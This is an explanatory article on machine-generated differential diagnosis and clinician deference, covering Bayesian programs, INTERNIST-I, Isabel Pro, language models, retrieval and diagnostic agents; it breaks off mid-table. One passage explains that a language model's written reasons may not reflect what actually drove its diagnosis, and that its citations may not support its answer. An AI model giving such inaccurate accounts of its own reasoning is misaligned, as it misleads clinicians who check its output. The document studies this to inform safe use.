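# Machine-generated differential diagnosis and how far clinicians should defer to it

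## What a differential diagnosis is and what it means to defer to a machine

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually in order of likelihood or danger. Clinicians build the list from what the patient tells them, a physical examination and tests, and shorten it as they learn more. A diagnostic decision support system is software that takes the patient's findings and suggests possible diagnoses to a clinician, who makes the decision. Many recent systems rely on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can read a case description and write out diagnoses with reasons.

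The benefit to the patient depends on how the clinician uses the list. A doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion may harm a patient she would have diagnosed correctly on her own, and if she rejects a correct suggestion, the software doesn't help. How far clinicians should defer therefore depends as much on their behaviour as on the accuracy of machines. When a decision may end a life, it also depends on law and ethics.

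### From chest pain to a working diagnosis

An invented patient, a 58-year-old woman, comes to an emergency department with chest pain. The pain is sharp, on the left side, and worse when she breathes in. It began the evening after she moved some furniture, and she is slightly short of breath.

Several explanations come to the doctor's mind before the examination starts. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by a US expert committee, describes this first step as pattern matching, in which the doctor compares the symptoms with mental models of diseases. When several models fit, they form a differential, and slower, analytical reasoning takes over. A doctor may never test for a condition that is missing from this early list. *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues,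 2025), a trial in four Swiss emergency departments, cites a large body of psychological research in which doctors' first hypotheses strongly shaped the information they then collected and the diagnosis they reached.

A strained muscle ranks high on likelihood alone. *Improving the performance of a triage scale for chest pain patients* gives the final diagnoses of 505 emergency patients with chest pain. Musculoskeletal pain accounted for 24.8%, and another 38.6% never received a diagnosis more specific than chest pain. Acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attack, made up 16.8%. Pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, made up 1.6%, and one patient had an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. These proportions vary a lot between settings. The US *Guideline for the Evaluation and Diagnosis of Chest Pain* (Gulati, Levy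 and colleagues, 2021) puts acute coronary syndrome at only 5.1% of emergency patients with chest pain.

A ranking by danger looks quite different. Gulati and colleagues want every evaluation to focus early on finding or excluding life-threatening causes, including acute coronary syndrome, aortic dissection and pulmonary embolism. So the doctor takes each in turn and asks what else she would expect to find if the patient had it. Pain that changes with breathing makes a heart attack less likely, and a normal electrocardiogram and normal blood tests for heart damage make it even less likely. Dissection tends to start suddenly, with a ripping pain that spreads to the back, and this patient describes none of this. Muscle strain and pulmonary embolism both still fit. On examination, the patient's pulse is 108 and her left calf is swollen.

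Embolism belonged on the list even before anyone looked at the calf, despite its 1.6%. *Dual processing model of medical decision-making* puts mortality from embolism at 25% without the blood thinner heparin and at 2.5% to 7.5% with it. In 1,000 chest pain patients of whom 16 have an embolism, treatment would then save about three lives. (The sum probably flatters treatment, since scans also pick up small clots that would have done no harm.)

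The physicians Pauker and Kassirer gave this reasoning an exact form with the test threshold. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* defines it as the probability of disease at which a clinician has no preference between ruling the disease out and testing for it. Let p be the probability of disease, B the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the net harm of treating someone who does not. If the clinician treats everyone who tests positive, and the test itself does no harm, testing is the better choice whenever

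p / (1 − p) > [(1 − specificity) × H] / [sensitivity × B]

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Suppose that treatment saves 20 in 100 people who have an embolism and kills 1 in 100 who do not, and that the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. All of these numbers except the 20 in 100 are only for illustration. The threshold is then about 0.5%, well below 1.6%. For a mild condition, B is small, so the threshold is higher and the doctor can stop considering the condition.

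Real tests do some harm, which raises the threshold and is one reason why doctors work in steps instead of scanning everybody with chest pain. In *Integrated management of acute pulmonary embolism and the post-pulmonary embolism syndrome*, Craciun, Avram and colleagues (2026) start with an explicit estimate of clinical probability, then use a blood test for D-dimer, a marker of clotting, and then a CT scan of the lung arteries if the first two steps cannot exclude a clot. One rule for combining those first two steps, YEARS, has three items: signs of a clot in the leg, coughing up blood, and the clinician's own view that embolism is the most likely diagnosis. Embolism is ruled out by a D-dimer below 1,000 ng/mL if none of these applies, or below 500 ng/mL if at least one does.

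The patient's D-dimer is 800. She needs a scan because of what the doctor saw on her calf. If the doctor hadn't looked at her legs, he or she would have sent the patient home on the same blood result.

"Ruled out" here means that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Van Maanen, la Roi-Teeuw and colleagues (2025), in *YEARS clinical decision rule for diagnosing pulmonary embolism*, followed 748 Dutch primary care patients with suspected embolism. The rule cleared 603 patients, three of whom (0.5%) had an embolism, against an internationally accepted limit of 3%. Of the 145 it marked for imaging, 38 had an embolism.

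The invented patient's scan also shows one, so embolism becomes her working diagnosis, the explanation the team acts on but stays ready to revise. The doctor still checks that it accounts for all the findings and that the patient has no second illness, but can begin treatment without being certain. As the National Academies put it, the aim is to reduce uncertainty enough to choose the next step well.

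### How often diagnosis goes wrong

Hautz and colleagues, citing the National Academies, state that diagnostic errors affect 5% to 15% of people who seek health care. Nobody keeps a register of such errors, so the figure depends heavily on who decides afterwards that a diagnosis was wrong, late or missing, and how they decide.

One method is to reread the records. For *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026), Marx, Hofmann and colleagues had two internists independently review the files of 347 patients from five Swiss hospitals using a 13-item checklist. They found at least one error in 52 patients (15%), and harm in 43 of those. But the reviewers initially agreed on an error in only 18 files, and another 32 were counted as having one after the reviewers had disagreed and discussed the case with senior colleagues.

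Some of these patients resemble the woman above. In one case, doctors paused a patient's blood thinner for a bowel procedure. Three days later the patient had sharp chest pain on breathing in, and oxygen levels fell. The team suspected pneumonia, saw nothing on the chest X-ray and waited. The patient fainted later that day, and a scan showed clots in both lungs. With another patient, doctors made the opposite mistake and let embolism crowd out the other possible diagnoses. They blamed it for a sudden decline and did not operate on the true cause, a flesh-destroying infection of the leg, until the next morning.

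A second method compares an early diagnosis with a later one. Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, did this for 515 patients at another Swiss hospital and found a discrepancy in 10.1%. They deliberately avoid the word "error". Ward doctors can observe a patient for days, while emergency doctors have only hours. The ward diagnosis may also be wrong, and hindsight tends to make the answer seem more obvious than it was. Another limitation is that five of the 44 participating physicians contributed about half the cases.

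Researchers also use autopsies, simulated patients, incident reports and malpractice claims. Autopsies give a firmer answer about the cause of death, but only for people who died. *Diagnostic Errors in Obstetric Morbidity and Mortality* cites a median rate of 23.5% for major errors across autopsy series. Malpractice claims cover only the cases that somebody chose to pursue. As expected from such different sources, the published emergency department rates in Ackfeld and colleagues' literature survey range from 5.7% to 50%, though most are between 10% and 15%. Averages also hide large differences between diseases. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* quotes miss rates of 2.2% for heart attack and 62.1% for spinal abscess.

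The causes of diagnostic errors matter more than their exact rate for judging whether software can help. Failure or delay in considering the correct diagnosis contributed to 40 of the 52 cases that Marx and colleagues identified, and a program that lists possible diagnoses addresses that problem. But delays in ordering tests contributed to 31 cases. Poor follow-up of physical findings was also common, and a list of diagnoses can't examine the patient.

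### Software that suggests, warns or acts alone

In the Swiss emergency trial, the doctor enters the signs and symptoms she considers relevant into a program called Isabel Pro, which suggests a list of diagnoses to consider. The list therefore can't reflect anything she missed when examining the patient.

Warning software runs in the background and interrupts when it detects a problem, as a prescribing system does when two drugs interact dangerously. The clinician doesn't have to consult it, and most of the time no warning appears. For the woman with chest pain, a warning might pop up if the doctor tried to discharge her with a raised D-dimer and no scan.

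Some software acts alone. An implanted defibrillator detects a lethal heart rhythm and delivers a shock with no doctor present, and a hospital could likewise let a program order the scan. Strictly speaking, a clinician can defer only to software that suggests or warns, because software that acts alone leaves the clinician no decision to hand over. The distinction can be less clear in practice. If a doctor approves every scan the program proposes without reading the case, the program in effect acts alone, even though her name is on the order.

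### Deference and the errors it can produce

Deference means adopting the machine's answer because the machine gave it, in place of one's own judgement. Suppose the doctor queries a suggesting system before she has examined the patient's legs, and it lists embolism third. If this prompts her to check the calves and she finds the swelling, she has used the software without deferring to it, because she suspects a clot on the basis of the swelling. She would be deferring if she ordered the scan simply because embolism was on the list.

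Deferring to a machine need not be a mistake. Doctors routinely accept results from laboratory analysers without repeating the chemistry. Over-reliance means following machine advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring advice that is right. Both definitions depend on the true diagnosis, which the doctor does not know when she decides. If a system is right 98 times in 100 and she always follows it, she over-relies twice but may still do better than she would have alone. A count of the cases where deference did harm means little without a count of those where it helped, so researchers track what clinicians do both when only the machine is right and when only the clinician is right.

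Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking. This habit of mind results in over-reliance when the output is wrong. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) says that people with this bias discount evidence that contradicts the output, and distinguishes two kinds of error.

Clinicians make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

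A doctor makes an error of omission by missing something because the machine did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that measured errors of both omission and commission. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% compared with no alerts at all, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the system failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than people who worked without the system. Omissions outnumbered commissions overall, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the three conditions, so the experiment does not establish that missing alerts mislead people more than bad advice does. Reassurance may still be a particular hazard, because automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine classifies a case as normal, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*.

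An omission and a case of under-reliance can look the same in a patient's file. A doctor who sends home a woman with a clot may have trusted a system that gave no warning, or dismissed a warning that it gave. Urging the doctor to be more sceptical of software might prevent the first error but would make the second more likely.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Studies of these errors differ in what they hold fixed and what they leave to chance.

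| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison on shared cases | Whether machine or doctor names the right diagnosis more often | What a doctor would do with the machine's list |
| Vignette experiment, with written cases in place of live patients | Whether right or wrong advice changes clinicians' answers | Whether they behave the same way on a shift |
| Patient trial | Whether access to the software changes care or outcomes | Often, which pieces of advice helped or misled |
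| Record of use | How often clinicians open, follow or override the software | Whether an override was justified, unless the true diagnosis is known |
| Survey | What clinicians believe and report about their own use | What they actually do |
| Ethical argument | Which decisions people ought to keep, and for what reasons | Whether its factual premises hold |

Vignette experiments are the natural way to study over-reliance, because researchers can plant wrong advice without endangering anyone. But they simplify diagnostic work. Hautz and colleagues point out that a vignette permits only errors of reasoning, because the participant gets all the relevant information at once and handles one case without interruption. A vignette about the woman with chest pain would mention her calf, whereas in the emergency department somebody has to look at it, perhaps with several other patients waiting. Hautz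 and colleagues offer this as one explanation for why they found no benefit in their own trial of a program that had done well on written cases.

Ethical arguments rest partly on such findings. If the case for human control is that people catch machines' mistakes, experiments can test how often they do. But a trial cannot determine whether a patient has a right to a human decision, even a less accurate one.

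## How diagnostic software produces its list

Diagnostic programs have used four main methods to turn a patient's findings into a list of diagnoses. They multiply probabilities, add up points assigned by experts, match the doctor's words against a database of diseases, or generate the list as text with an LLM. These methods fail in different ways, so how much weight a high-ranked diagnosis deserves depends on which method the program used.

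### Multiplying probabilities

Ledley and Lusted (1959), in *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, used symbolic logic, probability and value theory to analyse how doctors reason. Programmers took up the probability part in the form of Bayes' rule, which revises the probability of a disease when a new finding comes in. The calculation starts from the prior probability, meaning how common the disease is among such patients before anyone knows about the finding. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, meaning the share of patients with the disease who have the finding. The program does this for every disease on its list and divides each product by the sum of them all, so that the results add up to 1:

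P(disease | findings) = P(disease) × P(findings | disease) / [sum of the same product over all listed diseases]

A hospital with good records can estimate both the prior and the likelihood from past cases. Bland (2015), in *The Bayesian approach to computer-aided diagnosis*, takes the prior from the proportion of past patients with each diagnosis, and the likelihood from the proportion of patients with that diagnosis who had the symptom. For several symptoms, the simple method multiplies their likelihoods together.

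Take the woman with chest pain, and a program that knows only three diseases. All the figures in the first three rows are invented.

| | Muscle strain | Pneumonia | Pulmonary embolism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Share with a fast pulse | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Share with a swollen calf | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Probability after the pulse | 36% | 51% | 13% |
| Probability after pulse and calf | 13% | 18% | 69% |

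Based on the pulse alone, pneumonia is the most likely diagnosis. Adding the calf swelling raises the probability of embolism from 13% to 69%, because swelling is 15 times as common with embolism as with either of the other diseases.

The three probabilities add up to 100% whatever is wrong with her, so if she has a tear in the aorta, the program will divide that 100% among three wrong diagnoses. The best-known program of this kind, which F. T. de Dombal and colleagues developed in Leeds for acute abdominal pain, had this limit in practice. *Computer-aided Diagnosis* (Horrocks, McCann and colleagues, 1972) describes a computer linked to a terminal in a busy clinical department, where it performed the Bayesian analysis and displayed the probabilities. The program chose among seven diagnoses, which included "non-specific abdominal pain" but not a bleeding ovarian cyst.

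The program's probabilities can come from patient records or from clinicians' estimates. Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians*, ran the Leeds system on 472 patients, once with data from 600 earlier patients and once with probabilities estimated by six clinicians. Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, considers the lack of adequate data the main practical obstacle to using Bayes' rule. Even probabilities based on good data may not hold at another hospital. When Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested two versions of an abdominal pain program at three Scottish hospitals, both were less accurate than the clinicians. One possible reason is that priors differ between places, as the share of chest pain patients with acute coronary syndrome does.

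Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the findings are independent among patients with the same disease. Suppose the doctor has entered "swollen calf", and a nurse then measures the woman's calves and records that the left one is 3 cm larger. If the program treats the measurement as a separate finding with the same likelihoods, it multiplies by 0.3 and 0.02 a second time. Embolism rises from 69% to 97% and pneumonia falls from 18% to under 2%, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient. A doctor who would have investigated pneumonia at 18% may well not do so at 2%. The program should instead use the probability of the measurement in someone whose calf is already known to be swollen. That is close to 1 for all three diseases, so embolism should stay at about 69%.

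Most overlaps are less complete than this one, but fever, fast pulse and sweating still tend to occur together. Bland thinks independence "most unlikely" in practice but says some programs have worked quite well with the simple approach. The example shows how they can. In it, double counting exaggerates the lead of a disease that was already ahead, which makes the percentages wrong but doesn't change the order.

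A program that doesn't assume symptoms are independent needs far more data. Twenty yes-or-no findings can combine in more than a million ways, and no hospital has seen enough patients to count each combination. In *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, Gammerman and Thatcher (1991) reduced the number of combinations by using a series of statistical tests to pick out the symptoms most relevant to each of nine abdominal diagnoses. They reported that most diagnostic programs of the time still assumed independence.

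### Adding up points from experts

Some researchers gave up on probabilities. Szolovits and Pauker's *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* dates this change to the early 1970s, when the first "expert systems" appeared. These programs stored specialists' knowledge as rules or ratings.

MYCIN, a Stanford program for severe infections, had about 600 if-then rules. It worked backwards from a possible conclusion to the conditions in the relevant rules, and prompted the doctor for any missing fact. One rule gave the bacterium *Pseudomonas* a certainty factor of 0.4, on a scale from −1 (certainly not) to 1 (certain), if a blood culture grew rod-shaped bacteria that were negative on a Gram stain (a standard laboratory dye) and the patient had serious burns. If a second rule supported *Pseudomonas* with 0.5, the program combined the two as 0.4 + 0.5 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.7. This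 formula treats the two rules as separate evidence, so overlapping rules inflate the certainty, much as overlapping findings do under Bayes' rule. MYCIN could display the rules behind a conclusion, so a doctor who disagreed could find the step that was wrong. Hospitals never adopted it for routine care.

INTERNIST-I, from the University of Pittsburgh, was meant to cover the whole of internal medicine. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe a knowledge base of over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, which had taken 15 person-years to build. Three ratings connect them:

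- **Evoking strength** (0 to 5) is how strongly a finding should make a doctor consider this disease.
- **Frequency** (1 to 5) is how often patients with the disease have the finding.
- **Import** (1 to 5) is how badly the finding needs an explanation in any patient, whatever the disease.

Fever in alcoholic hepatitis has a frequency of 4, meaning that most patients with the disease have a fever, and an evoking strength of 0, meaning that a fever alone is no reason to consider the disease.

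The program turns the ratings into points and adds them up for each disease.

| Rating | Finding present and explained (evoking strength) | Finding expected but absent (frequency) | Finding present but unexplained (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

With invented ratings for the woman with chest pain, embolism might get 10 points for the pain on breathing, 4 for the fast pulse and 20 for the calf, and lose 4 because she has not coughed up blood, for a total of 30. Muscle strain might get 20 for the pain but lose 6 for the pulse and 10 for the calf, since it explains neither, for a total of 4.

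The program next works out which diseases compete and which could coexist. It treats two diseases as competitors if together they explain no more of the findings than one of them does alone. Strain adds nothing to what embolism explains, so the two compete. The program accepts the leading disease only if it is at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, slightly more than the 80 points for a finding that occurs in only one disease. Embolism is 26 points ahead, so the program asks for more information. If two to four diseases are within 45 points of the lead, it looks for the questions that would spread their scores furthest. If there are five or more, it asks about findings that are nearly always present in those diseases, to try to eliminate some of them. It asks about history first, then examination findings, then laboratory tests. If a scan then shows a clot, embolism might gain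 80 points while strain loses 40 for failing to explain it. The lead would grow to 146 points, and the program would conclude that she has an embolism.

Once the program concludes that a patient has an embolism, it sets aside every finding the embolism can explain and starts again on the remaining findings. This lets it diagnose several diseases in one patient, but it can't withdraw a conclusion when contradictory evidence arrives later.

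Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that a contributor typically spent two to four weeks full-time on one disease and read 50 to 250 articles. Contributors added a finding to the disease's profile only if two separate groups had reported it. The frequency ratings came from this reading, while the evoking strengths were mainly the expert opinion of Jack Myers, the Pittsburgh physician who led the medical work, and other senior clinicians.

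INTERNIST-I also double-counted related evidence. People with raised conjugated bilirubin (a bile pigment) in the blood usually have bilirubin in the urine too, and the program gave points for both. Miller and colleagues note that this favoured the most common explanation for a set of findings. They proposed an intermediate state, "abnormal bilirubin metabolism and transport", which would account for both results but earn points only once.

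In their 1982 evaluation, the program's most frequent fault was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it concluded that a patient had hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder that results from liver failure, and attributed the patient's low blood potassium to it. Low potassium helps bring on the disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. The disease profile did not distinguish causes from consequences. It also could not represent time, so a doctor could enter the woman's pain but not that it began the evening after she moved furniture. The designers judged the program too unreliable for clinical use.

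DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital first released in 1986, scores diseases in a similar way. It weighs how important each finding is, how strongly the finding supports each disease, and how common the disease is, and it shows the supporting evidence beside each suggestion. It has been used mainly in teaching.

### The "Greek Oracle"

According to Miller, a consultation with INTERNIST-I typically took 60 to 90 minutes. The doctor had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary, type it in, and wait while the program slowly processed it.

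In the "Greek Oracle" model of diagnostic software, as Shortliffe summarises it in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, the physician turned to the program for advice, answered its questions and otherwise deferred to it. The design wasted what the doctor could observe for herself and gave her too little control over how to use the program's knowledge. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, came to think that the model itself was the problem and had helped to keep doctors from adopting such systems. Shortliffe, who had built MYCIN, agreed with much of the criticism.

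The critics had spent years building an oracle themselves, and their criticism is partly about deference. If a doctor can only type and wait, it is hard for her to do anything with the result except accept or reject it. Miller's practical objection was that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case, and that they need help with a particular part of it.

The successor program, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), used the same knowledge base in a set of tools that took seconds or minutes. A doctor could enter a few findings and get a ranked list of diagnoses. Fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count produced 135 possibilities, with infection of the heart valves ranked first. She could also enter her own diagnosis for critique. QMR then listed the findings that diagnosis explained, the expected findings that were absent,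 and unmentioned findings worth checking next. For the woman with chest pain, a doctor who entered "muscle strain" would have seen that it did not explain the finding in the patient's calf.

### Matching free text to a disease database

Isabel Pro, the program in the Swiss emergency trial, removes most of the translation work by letting the doctor type findings in ordinary medical language. Marcin, Lüthi and colleagues explain in *Is language an issue?* how the software matches these findings to diseases. It first looks up each term in a file of synonyms, so that "upper abdominal pain" also brings in "upper stomach pain". It then searches a reference library and returns the diseases whose symptoms match most closely. The database is in English, so if a German term is missing from the synonym file, the software machine-translates it and tries again.

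If a phrase still has no match, the software removes "stop words" such as "and", "is" and "no", then searches for combinations of two or three words, and finally for single words. If a doctor typed "no calf swelling" and the phrase went through these steps, the search might treat the swelling as present because "no" had been removed. Entering only the findings the patient has is probably safer.

Because the order depends on matching words, the wording affects the result. Marcin and colleagues sent the same queries to the German and English versions within minutes of each other. On average the two lists shared about 26 diagnoses, and each had about nine that the other lacked. Seven of the top ten matched. The choice of findings also affects the result. When two investigators each picked the key symptoms from the same 20 cases, the right diagnosis appeared on the list in 16 cases for one and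 17 for the other, but not all the same ones. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.32.

The lists are long, averaging 38 diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was often included but ranked below third, so the doctor still has to do much of the ranking.

### How a language model writes a differential

An LLM can produce its list by predicting text, without a table of diseases. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* describes LLMs as designed primarily to predict the next words, given some initial text. For the woman with chest pain, that text is her record and an instruction such as "list the five most likely diagnoses in order". Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long series of numbers. Layer by layer, the model adjusts each token's numbers based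 on the other tokens, so the numbers for "swollen" come to reflect that the swelling is in her left calf and that she also has chest pain. It uses the final numbers to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. "Pulmonary embolism" comes first on the list if it is a likely continuation of the preceding text.

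A model can use details that the older programs could not handle, such as the moved furniture, the order in which symptoms appeared and the phrase "no ripping pain", without anyone coding them. But the model also generates the ranking as text. If "70%" appears next to embolism, that figure is a likely continuation of the text and need not come from multiplying a prior by likelihoods. The software often picks tokens with some randomness, so a second run on the same record may produce a different order.

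A language model also learns how common diseases are from its training text, and medical writing doesn't cover diseases in proportion to how many patients have them. An editorial, *Large Language Models for medical applications*, cites a study of 75 complex cases in which diagnostic success tracked how much had been written about a disease more closely than how many people get it. Publication counts would be a poor choice of priors for a Bayesian program. The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, and newer models may do better.

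Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each new token gets roughly the same amount of computation, so writing a longer text gives the model more computation for a hard case, and later steps can use the intermediate results. In the chest pain case, the model might write down each dangerous cause and the evidence against it before it produces the list. But if it mistakenly writes early on that the swelling is an old injury, everything that follows may build on that mistake.

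MYCIN's display of rules was a record of its calculation, but an LLM's explanation is not guaranteed to show how the model reached its diagnosis. The model generates both by the same process. If it writes the diagnosis first, the explanation that follows cannot have led to it. Reasons written first can influence the diagnosis, but it may still depend on something else in the record that they don't mention. Suppose a colleague has written "probably muscular" in the notes. The model might rank muscle strain first because of this remark, then cite the furniture and the sharp pain. Both reasons would be true and would support the diagnosis, so a doctor could check them against the patient without learning whether the remark had changed the answer. To find that out, somebody would have to delete the remark and run the model again, preferably several times.

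### Looking things up before answering

Document retrieval gives a model text to work from in addition to its training. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes CORA, a dermatology system that searches a database of guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The database stores each passage as a series of numbers that represents its meaning, so a search can find relevant passages even if they use different words. CORA plans a search, retrieves passages and assesses whether they are sufficient. If not, it rewrites the query to look for what is missing and searches again. Then it generates an answer with links to its sources.

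Retrieval helped weak models more than strong ones. On multiple-choice questions, Google's Gemma 3 gained 8.6 percentage points and OpenAI's GPT-5 gained 0.3. The gains were larger on questions from case reports published after the models' training, at 22.7 points for Gemma 3 and 3.4 for GPT-5. These results fit the idea that retrieval mostly supplies knowledge a model lacks. However, the comparisons include only questions for which CORA rated its material sufficient within three rounds of searching, which was fewer than half in each set, so they don't show what retrieval does when the search finds too little.

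Citations can be as misleading as fluent explanations. Chanda and colleagues warn that an answer may not reflect the retrieved documents even when the citations look relevant. They had physicians rate the sources for 192 answers that CORA produced with the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout. At least one source supported the answer in 80.2% of cases, but only 60.6% of the individual sources did. Even a supporting passage does not prove that the answer is right for this patient, since a guideline on muscle strain will support that diagnosis whether or not the patient has a strain.

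### Agents that order tests

The methods described so far start from findings somebody has already collected. An agent is an LLM that can also take actions to collect more. The software gives the model a set of permitted actions, and the model writes one, such as "order D-dimer". The software then carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads. This repeats until the model gives a final diagnosis.

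*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026) presents MIRA, an agent that works inside an isolated copy of an electronic record system. It takes the patient's history, orders and interprets laboratory tests and scans, writes a differential diagnosis and plans treatment, including prescriptions and admissions. In simulations based on real cases, it diagnosed patients more accurately than physicians did.

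*The Curious Language Model* (2025) simulates consultations by having a second model play both patient and laboratory for the diagnostic agent. The second model is told the true disease but instructed not to name it. As the patient, it must answer tersely and without medical vocabulary, and it may have only some of the usual symptoms. The agent can ask it a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. This makes it practical to run thousands of practice consultations, but the simulated patient has only the symptoms that the second model associates with the disease.

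An agent can choose its next step by estimating how each option would change the probabilities. In the Bayes example, which uses invented figures, the probability of embolism is 13% after the fast pulse is found. Examining the woman's calves would reveal swelling in about 6% of such patients and raise the probability to 69%. In the rest, it would fall to 9.5%. The agent can make the same estimate for a blood test or a scan, and weigh each option against its cost and risk. INTERNIST-I did something similar when it looked for the question that would spread the scores furthest. An LLM agent may not do this arithmetic, and may simply name the test that doctors usually order at this point.

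An agent inside a record system can only request an examination of the legs, and somebody still has to carry it out.

### What the doctor sees, and when

The same list can reach the doctor in different ways, and the designer's choices affect how easy it is to defer.

A clinician can see the software's list before or after forming her own view. Seeing it early can still change which questions she asks, for better or worse. If she sees it later, she can compare it with her own view, but she may already have sent the patient for the wrong test. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians recorded a diagnosis for each of 40 cases before they saw any suggestions. Some doctors choose this order themselves. Trainee general practitioners in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, typically described working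 out their own ideas first and then using an LLM to check them. One said they took inspiration from the LLM without letting it persuade them.

The distinction between before and after is less clear when the software takes part throughout the consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a move from systems that give a single answer to ones that support the doctor in conversation or across the whole consultation.

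Designers must also decide how many diagnoses to show. The orthopaedic physicians saw one main diagnosis and five alternatives, whereas Isabel Pro shows dozens. A single answer is quick to read and easy to adopt, but if it is "muscle strain", the doctor won't see the woman's embolism listed. A list of 38 will probably include embolism, and the doctor still has to choose among the entries. But a doctor can still defer to a long list by assuming that anything missing from it is not worth considering. Each entry may also come with an explanation, and *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares formats for these.

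Finally, the software can wait for a request or interrupt with an alert. *Retrieval-Augmented Framework for LLM-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes traditional decision support as largely rule-based alerts, reminders and recommendations. An alert can reach a doctor who feels sure of her diagnosis and would never have asked for help, but false alarms are a drawback. Suppose 16 in 1,000 patients with chest pain have an embolism, and a program detects it with the 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity used earlier. It would correctly flag about 14 of the 16 and wrongly flag about 98 of the other 984, so seven in eight warnings would be false. Raising the threshold for an alert would reduce the number of false warnings, but the program would miss more of the 16.

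## Comparisons of machines and doctors on the same cases

The simplest way to compare diagnostic software with doctors is to give both the same cases and count the correct answers. Language models have scored higher than doctors in the best-known recent comparisons, often by about 10 percentage points or more. Many of the test conditions favored the software, but most of these tests used models that are now well behind the best.

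### Difficult cases from journals

In 1994 Berner and colleagues published a test of four diagnostic programs in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Nobody has released the cases publicly, so the answers are unlikely to be in a language model's training data. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used six of the cases to test o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024. Its median score was 97%, compared with 92% for the older GPT-4 and 74% for doctors who used conventional reference material. The scores reflect sound reasons and sensible next steps as well as the diagnosis. With only six cases, none of o1-preview's leads was statistically significant.

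The same journal publishes clinicopathological conferences, which discuss puzzling real cases in detail. In 143 such cases, o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis 78.3% of the time and ranked it first 52% of the time. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* cites a 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues in which a version of Google's PaLM 2 included the right diagnosis among its first ten in 59.1% of 302 cases, compared with 44.4% for twenty internists. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which had to ask for each finding, correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians.

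The choice of cases is much of the reason the doctors scored low. Journals publish these cases because they are rare or misleading, and a generalist would normally call in a specialist for one. Published cases may also have been in the models' training data. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this and found that o1-preview was right in 79.8% of cases from before its training cutoff and 73.5% of later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

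### Seventy-six emergency patients in Boston

Brodeur and colleagues also used the records of 76 randomly selected patients who were admitted to a Boston teaching hospital from its emergency department. Two experienced internists and OpenAI's o1 read the same text from three points in each patient's stay and listed their diagnoses without seeing the patient.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists what the text contained. At triage it was mostly a nurse's note, the main complaint, vital signs and a presumptive diagnosis. The emergency doctor's notes added a history, an examination, test results and the doctor's own reasoning. The admission notes included the ward team's assessment and plan.

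Two other internists read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and settled on a final diagnosis. They then graded every list from 0 to 5. The table shows how often a list scored 4 or 5, meaning it contained the final diagnosis or something very close.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
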